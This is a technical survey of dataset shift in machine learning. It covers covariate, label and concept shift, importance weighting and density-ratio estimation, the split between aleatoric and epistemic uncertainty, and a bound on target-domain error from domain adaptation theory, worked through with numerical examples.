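# Dataset shift, out-of-distribution detection and calibration in deep learning before 2018

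## How training data and real data can differ

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A spam filter that took years to build may receive kinds of spam that did not exist when its developers gathered their examples. A company may write image software for its own cameras and then want to sell it for other makes. Both examples come from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), the edited volume that gave the field its name.

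Between 2000 and 2017, statisticians and machine learning researchers studied how real data can differ from training data. They also worked on the related problems of recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data and making a model's confidence match its accuracy. Few of them had advanced AI in mind, but people who study its risks began to draw on the work around 2015. The work is relevant to a failure they later named goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system remains capable in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

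### The assumption behind ordinary training

A supervised learning model learns from pairs of an input x (the pixels of a photograph, the words of an email) and a correct output y (the object shown, spam or legitimate). Statisticians treat these pairs as random draws from a joint distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each combination occurs. The training distribution produces the examples the model learns from, and the test distribution produces the examples it is later used or evaluated on. Either distribution can be factored as p(y|x)p(x) or as p(x|y)p(y). Most of the field's vocabulary classifies shifts by which of these factors has changed.

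Training searches for parameters that give a low average loss on the training examples. If later examples come from the same distribution, the average loss on a held-out sample is a good estimate of the average loss in use. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amos Storkey observed that textbook methods assume either that the two distributions match or that any difference between them doesn't matter. If they do not match, a good score on held-out data is not reliable evidence that the model will do well in use.

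Most of the models in this literature are neural network classifiers. For K possible classes the network computes K raw scores z₁, …, z_K, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

For example, the softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and this maximum softmax probability (MSP) serves as its confidence. The softmax has no entry for "none of these", so a network with ten classes, one for each digit, will divide all its probability among the digits even if the input is a photograph of a dog.

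The usual training loss is the negative log likelihood (NLL), which is −log of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that the expected NLL is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true p(y|x). This expectation is over the training distribution, so the loss barely constrains the output for inputs where p(x) is close to zero in training.

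### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same (statisticians call an input a "covariate"). Storkey's example is a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer within five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk associated with a given habit. Storkey argued that this shift does not harm a model that has captured the true relation between inputs and outputs. Most models only approximate that relation, and they fit best where training examples are dense. The next section covers reweighting the training examples to address this problem.

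In label shift, which the older literature calls prior probability shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, suppose the word "prize" occurs in 90% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. If half of the training messages are spam, a training message containing the word is spam with probability 0.9. In an inbox where only one message in ten is spam, that probability falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5. Anyone who knows the new class frequencies can correct the filter by substituting them for the old ones in Bayes' rule.

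Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. For example, a news service that has learned what a reader likes will make mistakes when the reader loses interest in football, even if the articles stay the same. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, added this type because the 2009 volume had left it out, and they judged it the hardest type that anyone had tackled. They also defined the types by the direction of cause. Under their definitions, covariate shift arises only where the inputs determine the class, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift arises only where the class produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Both factors of the joint distribution can also change at once, but they set such cases aside as "impossible to solve" for the time being.

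Storkey also lists kinds of shift that describe how a change comes about. In domain shift, the underlying quantity stays the same but its measurement changes, as when inflation alters what a price means or lighting alters how a colour looks in a photograph. In source component shift, the data come from several sources whose proportions vary. For example, a shop may start to buy a product from a different mix of factories. Sample selection bias arises when some cases are less likely than others to enter the training set, just as a street survey tends to miss people with poor mobility. Economists had studied selection bias since the 1970s. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat it as a cause of shift rather than a type, because its effect depends on the selection rule. Selection can produce covariate shift if it depends only on the inputs, label shift if it depends only on the class, and any of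 the types if it depends on both.

Researchers did not always use these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found half a dozen names for dataset shift in general, and they quote one paper that used "covariate shift" for a change in p(y|x), which the usual definition holds fixed. The phrase "internal covariate shift", which also appears in the deep learning literature, is associated with batch normalization, a training technique that Guo and colleagues describe as reducing shifts in the activations of a network's hidden layers. It is unrelated to a mismatch between training data and data in use.

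### Early evidence from image collections

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) measured how much accuracy object recognition loses under a realistic shift. They first tested whether a classifier could tell image collections apart. They trained it on 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections to name the collection an image came from, then tested it on 300 new images from each. If all the collections had sampled the same visual world, the classifier could have done no better than chance, 8%. It got 39% right, and accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Even when they cropped images from five collections to show only cars, the classifier reached 61%, against 20% for chance. Caltech-101 favoured side views, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

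The main experiment used six image collections and two objects, "car" and "person". Each classifier was trained on one collection and tested on all six. It was scored by average precision, which is high when images that contain the object rank above images that do not. For finding images that contain a car, average precision was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. For drawing a box around each car, it fell from 72.4% to 44.8%.

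Results for single collections are hard to interpret because the collections differ in difficulty. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7% on the car task, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%. "Person" classifiers trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other collections than on their own, helped by the very easy pictures in two of them. These differences cancel out in the overall averages, since each collection serves as the test set equally often on both sides of the comparison. Label shift cannot explain the fall either, because every test in the car task used 50 images with the object and 1,000 without. The fall reflects both a change in p(x), because photographers frame objects differently from one collection to the next, and a change in p(y|x), because annotators draw the boundaries of a category differently.

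Torralba and Efros also found that, for training a car detector to be tested on PASCAL, one image from the LabelMe collection was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL image. They estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 50,000 LabelMe examples.

These classifiers were support vector machines, which find a separating boundary between classes, and they worked on image features that researchers had designed by hand. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the naming game with three huge collections from the internet and a modern neural network, which reached 84.7% accuracy against a chance level of 33.3%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. When a single collection was split into several fake "datasets", the network could not learn to tell them apart, so it must have found real differences between the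 original collections. The result shows that the distributions still differ, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses in moving between them, as the 2011 experiment did.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can be unsure because the outcome is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has had too little data (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most people would treat as pure chance. Someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance, so the uncertainty would then have been epistemic.

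The distinction matters because an unfamiliar input should raise epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017) tested this in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, using networks that estimated both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. One network learned to estimate depth from outdoor photographs in the Make3D dataset. As its training set grew from a quarter of the dataset to the whole, its average epistemic variance on Make3D test images fell from 7.73 to 2.78. When the network trained on the whole set was tested on indoor photographs from another dataset, its epistemic variance was 4.87, while its aleatoric variance hardly changed (0.485 on Make3D, 0.461 on the indoor photographs). Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data.

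Their second task fits that conclusion less well. A network trained to label the pixels of road scenes showed almost nine times its usual epistemic uncertainty on indoor scenes, as expected. But its aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, so the two estimates are not fully separate in practice.

Later critics doubted the categories themselves. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the literature uses each word for several different mathematical quantities, and that two words cannot cover everything researchers want to measure. A position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), gives an example in which the data leave only two candidate models, each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among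 plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that remain plausible. The words are still useful for describing what a method aims to measure, but a number labelled "epistemic uncertainty" is hard to interpret without the formula used to compute it.

### Three questions about a model in use

Before 2018, researchers in the field studied three questions: whether a model stays accurate on new data, whether a change in one input or a whole stream of inputs can be detected, and whether the model's stated confidence is right, so that predictions made at 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

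Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A model may stay accurate on images that a detector correctly flags as new, or it may lose accuracy while its confidence falls to match. Guo and colleagues illustrate the third question with a diagnostic network that should pass control to a human doctor when its confidence is low. This arrangement depends on the confidence being right for the patients who actually arrive, but the correction methods they studied assume that training and test data come from the same distribution.

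Experiments on all three questions often use the same few image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes. ImageNet is much larger, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes in its standard form. Researchers often trained a network on one dataset and took out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs from a different distribution than the training data, from another. This is convenient, but it produces larger differences from the training data than most systems would meet in use.

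### A short timeline, 2000 to 2017

- 2000: Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" and proposed giving more weight to training examples that resemble the test data.
- 2005: Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems.
- 2006: A workshop at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference brought together researchers on differing training and test distributions. The *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* volume grew out of it and appeared in 2009.
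- 2011: Torralba and Efros measured the cost of moving between image collections.
- 2012: Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed a common terminology. In the same year deep neural networks began to take over image recognition.
- 2016: Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the softmax probability as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Gal and Ghahramani derived uncertainty estimates from dropout, the random switching-off of units in a network, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues derived them from several separately trained networks. Amodei, Olah and colleagues put robustness to distributional shift on a list of practical problems in AI safety.
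- 2017: Guo and colleagues found that modern networks, unlike those of 2005, were badly calibrated, and Kendall and Gal combined the two kinds of uncertainty in one vision model.

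## Reweighting training examples to correct for covariate shift

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift, in which only the distribution of inputs changes. It multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight, which is high for inputs more common in the test data than in the training data and low for inputs less common there. The model then fits the training examples as if they had the same mix of inputs as the test data. Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out the theory in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Survey statisticians already used the same correction. If young people are half as likely as everyone else to answer a questionnaire, the analyst counts each young person's answers twice.

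### The reweighting identity

Let ℓ(h(x), y) be the loss of a model h on an input x whose correct output is y. The test risk, which is the model's expected loss on test data, is

$$R_{\text{test}}(h) = \iint \ell(h(x), y)\, p(y|x)\, p_{\text{test}}(x)\, dx\, dy$$

Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) does not change the value:

$$R_{\text{test}}(h) = \iint \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\, \ell(h(x), y)\, p(y|x)\, p_{\text{train}}(x)\, dx\, dy = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\, \ell(h(x), y)\big]$$

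Here w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x) is the importance weight. The last expression is an average over the training distribution, so labelled training examples are enough to estimate it once the weights are available. The weights depend only on inputs, so the method needs no labels from the test data.

The derivation assumes that p(y|x) is the same in training and test, and that the training inputs cover every region where test inputs can fall. Without this coverage, computing the weight would require dividing by zero.

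For example, suppose that 90% of the training data are of type A (photographs taken by day, say) and 10% are of type B (photographs taken at night), while the test data are half and half. A model makes errors on 5% of type A and 40% of type B. Its error rate on the training distribution is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%, but its error rate on the test distribution is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40%, or 22.5%. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for type A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for type B. Weighting the training errors gives the test figure:

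$$0.9 \times 0.556 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 5 \times 40\% = 2.5\% + 20\% = 22.5\%$$

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Among 1,000 training examples, the 100 of type B now carry half of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on a small part of the sample. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)^2]}$$

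In the example, the average squared weight is 0.9 × 0.556² + 0.1 × 5², or 2.78, so the 1,000 weighted training examples provide about as much information as 360 examples from the test distribution. This rule of thumb ignores where the errors occur. Here most of them are in type B, where the weights are largest, so the true loss of precision is greater. The weighted error rate has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, and about 180 labelled examples from the test distribution would give the same precision.

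### When weighting helps and when it only adds noise

Whether the correction is worth this drawback depends on the model family, the set of functions that training can choose from. A family is misspecified if none of its members matches the true relation p(y|x). For example, if the true relation is a curve and the family contains only straight lines, the best line for one part of the curve fits poorly elsewhere. The best line therefore depends on where the inputs lie, and the weights move the fit toward the region where the test inputs lie. Shimodaira proved that for a misspecified model, the ratio p_test(x)/p_train(x) is the best weight as the sample size approaches infinity.

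For a correctly specified model, he proved instead that equal weights are best. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument. Suppose the parameters θ* reproduce the true p(y|x). At any input x, the expected negative log likelihood of other parameters θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative, so θ* has the lowest expected loss at every input, and therefore under every distribution of inputs. Changing the weights cannot change the solution that training is approaching, but uneven weights reduce the effective sample size.

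In practice, models are almost always somewhat misspecified and samples are finite. Shimodaira found that the best weights for moderate samples lie between equal weights and the full ratio. A common way to get such weights is to raise the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 weights every example equally and λ = 1 gives the full ratio. The table applies this to the example with 1,000 training examples, after rescaling the weights to average one.

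| Exponent λ | Share of total weight on type B | Weighted error rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8.5% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13.75% | 800 |
| 1 | 50% | 22.5% | 360 |

Halving the exponent keeps most of the sample's information, but the estimated error is still far below the true 22.5%. This bias may be acceptable in training, because a model that gives type B a quarter of the weight may still predict better than one trained on the fully corrected but noisier sample.

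Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe an alternative called relative weighting, which divides p_test(x) by a mixture of the two densities instead of by p_train(x) alone:

$$w_\lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{(1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{train}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

These weights cannot exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, the weight on type B falls from 5 to 1.67, and no input can receive a weight above 2, however rare it is in training.

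### Choosing a model under covariate shift

An analyst who flattens the weights has to choose the exponent. Analysts usually make such choices by cross-validation, which splits the training examples into parts, trains on all but one and measures the loss on the one left out. Under covariate shift, this favours models that do well on the training inputs. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed multiplying the loss on each held-out example by that example's importance weight.

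Their proof applies the reweighting identity to one held-out example at a time. The model did not train on that example, so its weighted loss equals the test risk on average. Averaging over all n examples gives an unbiased estimate of the risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The result holds for any loss function and any learning method, but it assumes the analyst knows the true ratio.

In a simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted straight lines to noisy points from a wave-shaped curve. The 150 training inputs were centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test inputs were centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The curve falls around 1 and rises around 2, so a line fitted to the bulk of the training data keeps falling where the curve rises. They chose the exponent from eleven values between 0 and 1 and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The average test error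 was 0.356 when they chose it by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they used the weighted version. Choosing the best exponent using the test data gave 0.069. Noise in the outcomes accounts for 0.0625 of each figure.

The weighted version came close to the best achievable result. Estimating the two densities from data, including 100 unlabelled test inputs, increased the errors only slightly. But this problem had a single input variable, so both densities were easy to estimate.

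Unbiasedness can also be misleading when large weights are rare. Suppose that type B made up only one in a thousand training examples, so that its weight was 500. In about 82% of samples of 500 training examples, the model would make no error on type B, usually because the sample contained no type B, and the weighted error rate would be about 2.5%. In the other 18%, each type B error would add 100 percentage points to the estimate, which brings the average across all samples up to 22.5%. This may help to explain why, as Kimura and Hino report, estimates of the weighted risk in Kouw and Loog's 2016 experiments were consistently below the true expected error.

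### Estimating the ratio

Survey designers may know how likely each person was to enter the sample, and can then compute the weights directly from those probabilities. In most machine learning problems nobody knows the training or test density, so the analyst has to estimate their ratio from training inputs and unlabelled test inputs.

One way to compute the weights is to estimate the training and test densities separately, then divide the test density by the training density. In *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) considered this ineffective because density estimation is hard when inputs have many dimensions and no simple formula fits them. Division can also magnify estimation errors. If the true training density at some input is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, the weight is ten times too large.

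Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, showed that this approach works better than its reputation suggests for one basic task, estimating the average of a bounded function over the test distribution. They discard every example whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold B. If true ratios near or above B are rare in the test data, and both density estimates are accurate enough, the number of labelled examples needed for an error of ε grows only as B²/ε². The estimate of the training density must be B times more accurate than that of the test density, because it is the denominator of the ratio. They assume that the densities belong to a class that can be learned efficiently, such as mixtures of Gaussians. The distribution of natural images has no such simple form.

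Most methods estimate the ratio directly. Kernel mean matching looks for weights that make the training inputs, once weighted, resemble the test inputs on average. Many different weightings would match the plain average, so the method compares averages over a very large set of features at once. A kernel K(x, ·), a function that measures the similarity between two inputs, defines these features. The weights r minimise

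$$\left\| \int K(x, \cdot)\, r(x)\, p_{\text{train}}(x)\, dx - \int K(x, \cdot)\, p_{\text{test}}(x)\, dx \right\|^2$$

In practice, sample averages replace the integrals, and standard software can find the unique solution. But the result depends on the kernel's width, and Kanamori and colleagues noted that the usual choice, the median distance between examples, had no strong justification. The theory is also weaker than the method's popularity suggests. Adil and Błasiok point out that the standard guarantee for estimating an average requires as many examples, up to constant factors, as fitting a model to the training data and averaging its predictions over the test inputs.

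Another approach is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, much as Torralba and Efros trained one to name the collection an image came from. If there are equally many training and test inputs, the weight for an input is P/(1 − P), where P is the classifier's probability that the input came from the test set. For type B in the example, P is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.833, which gives the correct weight of 5. The analyst can tune the classifier with ordinary cross-validation. However, accurate weights require accurate probabilities, and when P is close to 1, a small error in P causes a large error in the weight. If the true value is 0.99 and the classifier gives 0.999, the weight rises from 99 to 999.

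The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) writes the estimated ratio ŵ(x) as a weighted sum of simple non-negative functions, such as bumps centred on test inputs. If ŵ were correct, ŵ(x)p_train(x) would equal the test density, so KLIEP minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The only part of that divergence that depends on ŵ is the average of −log ŵ(x) over the test inputs. KLIEP therefore maximises the average of log ŵ(x) over those inputs, while requiring ŵ to average one over the training inputs so that ŵ(x)p_train(x) remains a proper density.

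Kanamori and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a squared error, in a method they called least-squares importance fitting:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\int \big(\hat{w}(x) - w(x)\big)^2 p_{\text{train}}(x)\, dx = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\hat{w}(x)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\hat{w}(x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The left-hand side can be minimised without knowing the ratio w. Since w(x)p_train(x) equals p_test(x), the cross term is an average over test inputs. The remaining term in w does not depend on the estimate, so it can be ignored. In the two-type example, with unknown weights a for type A and b for type B, the quantity to minimise is ½(0.9a² + 0.1b²) − (0.5a + 0.5b). Setting its derivatives to zero gives a = 0.5/0.9 and b = 0.5/0.1, the correct weights.

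A simplified version drops the requirement that the coefficients be non-negative, so it only involves solving a system of linear equations. Kanamori and colleagues reported that it was about as accurate as the best existing method and faster than the alternatives. Users can also choose the settings of KLIEP and the least-squares methods with a form of cross-validation, an advantage over kernel mean matching.

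### Where the correction breaks down

Even a perfectly estimated ratio may be useless if the weights vary too much. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) proves error bounds for weighted learning that grow with the average squared weight, which also determines the effective sample size. *Stratified Learning* (Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues, 2021) cites this result as a reason to distrust predictions that rely on large weights.

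High dimensions make this problem much worse. Suppose that training and test inputs both follow normal distributions with unit variance, and that the test mean is shifted by one standard deviation in each of d independent dimensions. The average squared weight is e^d, so 1,000 weighted training examples carry about as much information as 370 unweighted ones when d is 1, about 7 when d is 5, and less than one when d is 10. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values. These are far from independent, but slight differences between training and test data across many of them can still add up to extreme weights.

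The ratio also becomes harder to estimate as the number of dimensions grows. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, used neural networks to estimate known ratios from 3,000 inputs. The mean squared error on the training distribution was 0.013 with one dimension, 0.117 with two and 1.351 with five. On the test distribution, where large ratios are more common, it rose from 0.051 with one dimension to 37.078 with five. The true ratio also varies more in five dimensions, but its variance on the training distribution rises only from 1 to 5, while the error there grows about a hundredfold. For distributions that lie far apart, Kimura and Hino describe a partial remedy, which is to construct a chain of intermediate datasets, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiply the results. This makes each estimate easier, but the true ratio can still be extreme.

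Autenrieth and colleagues estimate the probability that an object with given inputs belongs to the training set, sort all objects into five groups by this probability and train a separate model within each group, instead of using the ratio as a weight. Within a group, the training and test inputs have roughly the same distribution. An error in a very small probability can change a weight enormously, but it affects this method only if it moves an object into another group. The method suits astronomy, where bright objects are more likely to have labels. On a standard supernova classification task, it reached an AUROC (the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.958, the best result reported at the time. Some bias remains because the training and test inputs within a group still differ slightly, and groups with too few training examples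 add more bias because they must use examples from neighbouring groups.

Reweighting cannot help with inputs that never occur in training. If the training data contained no type B, the model's error rate on that type could be anything from 0% to 100%, and its overall test error anything from 2.5% to 52.5%. Adil and Błasiok note that when training and test inputs do not overlap, the task is impossible even for someone who knows both densities exactly. Reweighting can therefore correct for situations that were rare in training but not for new ones. An analyst may not notice that a type of input is missing from training, because a density estimate that spreads a little probability everywhere will still produce finite weights.

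The assumption that p(y|x) stays the same is harder to check. Suppose night-time photographs in the test data come from a new camera, and the model's error rate on them is 60% instead of 40%. The true test error is then 32.5%, but the weighted training error is still 22.5%. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from unlabelled test inputs, because they carry no information about the outputs. If some test labels are available, Autenrieth and colleagues suggest comparing training and test outcomes within each of their groups, because the two should agree on average under covariate shift. Passing this check does not confirm the assumption, since changes in p(y|x) can cancel out within a group. AI safety researchers later objected to relying on assumptions of this kind.

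### Weights in large neural networks

Classical theory assumed that a model cannot fit every training example, so importance weights determine which examples it fits best. Large neural networks can often fit them all, which leaves the weights with little effect. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to separate cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 while giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network predicted each class. This effect faded as training continued, and networks trained with very different weights ended up making similar predictions.

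Their explanation builds on a theorem about linear classifiers. If a linear boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually approaches the boundary with the widest margin between them, which is the same for any positive weights. In the two-type example, a network that already classifies every training example of both types correctly has little to gain by trading accuracy on type A for accuracy on type B. This resembles Shimodaira's result that a correctly specified model does not need weights, except that a network can fit all of its few type B examples and still do badly on new ones.

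Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and early stopping each restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout did not. L2 regularisation and early stopping prevent the network from fitting the training data completely, so it has to trade off errors on different examples, and the weights can influence that trade-off. They weighted whole classes rather than individual inputs, and did not test whether estimated density ratios help under covariate shift. But the argument about separable data applies to any fixed positive weights.

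Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, replied that part of the problem was the usual two-step procedure, which estimates the weights first and then trains the classifier. Weights are hard to estimate from raw images, so it would be better to compute them from features a network has learned. But a network trained without good weights learns features suited to the wrong distribution, so each step needs the result of the other.

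Dynamic importance weighting alternates between estimating the weights and training the network. For each small batch, it passes training examples and a few examples from the test distribution through the current network, estimates weights by kernel mean matching on the network's internal features or losses, and updates the network with those weights. It outperformed earlier weighting methods on image datasets with incorrect training labels or changed class frequencies.

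The two papers are compatible. Fang and colleagues recompute the weights throughout training, and a weight close to zero effectively removes an example, such as one with a wrong label, before the network has fitted it. Their method also needs a small set of labelled examples from the test distribution, which the original method was designed to do without. With those labels it can estimate a ratio for inputs and outputs jointly, so it does not have to assume that p(y|x) is unchanged.

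### Ratios with no upper limit

Most guarantees for importance weighting assume that the ratio of test density to training density never exceeds some fixed value. This assumption fails even for two normal distributions with the same variance and different means, because their ratio grows without limit in one direction. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a test density of −log(x), which becomes infinite as x approaches 0. Weighting can still work with an unbounded ratio if large values are rare enough. In this example, the average squared weight is 2, so the effective sample size is half the number of training examples.

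Xu and colleagues used this fact to study when weighting is unnecessary. If the ratio never exceeds B, a model's expected squared error on the test distribution is at most B times its expected squared error on the training distribution, because no region can become more than B times as common. They proved a similar result for unbounded ratios whose large values are rare enough. Under their main condition, an unweighted model's test error is at most its training-distribution error multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size, plus a small extra term. For shifted normal distributions, the factor grows faster, but still more slowly than any power of the sample size. A flexible model that learns the true relation from enough training data will therefore also learn it for the test inputs without weighting.

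Their simulation compared neural networks trained with and without weights on a problem with five input variables. With 3,000 labelled examples and little noise, the mean squared error on the test distribution was 0.119 without weights, 0.193 with the true ratio and 0.332 with an estimated ratio. The order was the same at all six sample sizes and all three noise levels they tried. A plausible reason is that weighting reduces the effective sample size. For the distributions they used, the average squared weight is 6, so 3,000 weighted examples carry about as much information as 500 unweighted ones. The shift still hurt the unweighted network, whose error was nearly four times higher on the test distribution than on the training distribution (0.119 against 0.032).

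These results favour models that are flexible enough to approximate the true relation. Xu and colleagues warn that leaving out the weights is not always safe, and cite a proof that, for some constrained kernel regression problems, the unweighted estimate improves more slowly on the test distribution than on the training distribution. Kimura and Hino cite work from 2023 showing that weighting can still be necessary for flexible models if they are misspecified.

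Liu and colleagues took the other route and asked what it would take to estimate an unbounded ratio well enough to use it. They first estimate the relative ratio φ, which compares the test density with a mixture of both densities and cannot exceed 1/α, where α is the share of test data in the mixture. They then cut off the highest values and convert the result back to an ordinary ratio:

$$w(x) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\phi(x)}{1 - \alpha\,\phi(x)}$$

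As φ approaches 1/α, the denominator approaches zero and the ratio becomes very large, so the cut-off has to come before the conversion. The cut-off rises as the amount of data grows, which lets the estimate approach the true ratio.

They proved that kernel regression with these estimated weights can improve almost as fast as the best possible method if all moments of the true ratio are finite and unlabelled inputs are plentiful. The number of unlabelled inputs must grow with the square of the number of labelled examples for the least smooth ratios their theory covers, and closer to proportionally for smoother ones. Large unlabelled collections are common for text and images, which makes this condition easier to meet. The theory also requires the true relation to lie within the family of functions that the kernel defines, so it does not cover the misspecified case, for which Shimodaira had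 recommended weighting.

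## Adapting to a new domain without labels from it

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model for a target domain using labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled inputs from the target. For example, a company may use email that its current users have marked as spam or legitimate to build a filter for a new user who has not marked any. Importance weighting uses the same kinds of data, but it assumes that p(y|x) is the same in both domains. The main theory of domain adaptation assumes instead that some classifier available to the learner does well in both.

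### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in the target domain. The result covers problems with two classes. Let H be the family of classifiers that training can choose from, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in the source and target domains. Every h in H satisfies

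$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S, T) + \lambda$$

The source error is easy to estimate from held-out source examples. The second term measures how far apart the two domains are:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in H} \big|\Pr_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\big|$$

Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all such pairs. Ben-David and colleagues preferred this to a distance that compares the probabilities of every possible set of inputs, because that distance cannot in general be estimated accurately from finite samples and includes differences that have no effect on the classifiers in H.

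The last term is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H achieves on both domains (it is unrelated to the exponent λ used for flattening weights):

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H} \big[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves this minimum. When h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most that of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because the source and target errors of h* sum to λ.

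Suppose that h has a source error of 5%, that the rate at which any two classifiers disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between the domains, and that h* is wrong on 2% of source inputs and 3% of target inputs, so λ is 5%. The target error of h is then at most 5% + 10% + 5%, or 20%. If λ were 50%, the bound would be 65%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from guessing at random between two classes.

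### Estimating the divergence

A classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs, like the one used to estimate importance weights, also gives an estimate of the divergence. If its error rate is e on a held-out set with equal numbers of inputs from each domain, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). This is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance, 1.6 if it is wrong on 10% of inputs, and 2 if it is always right.

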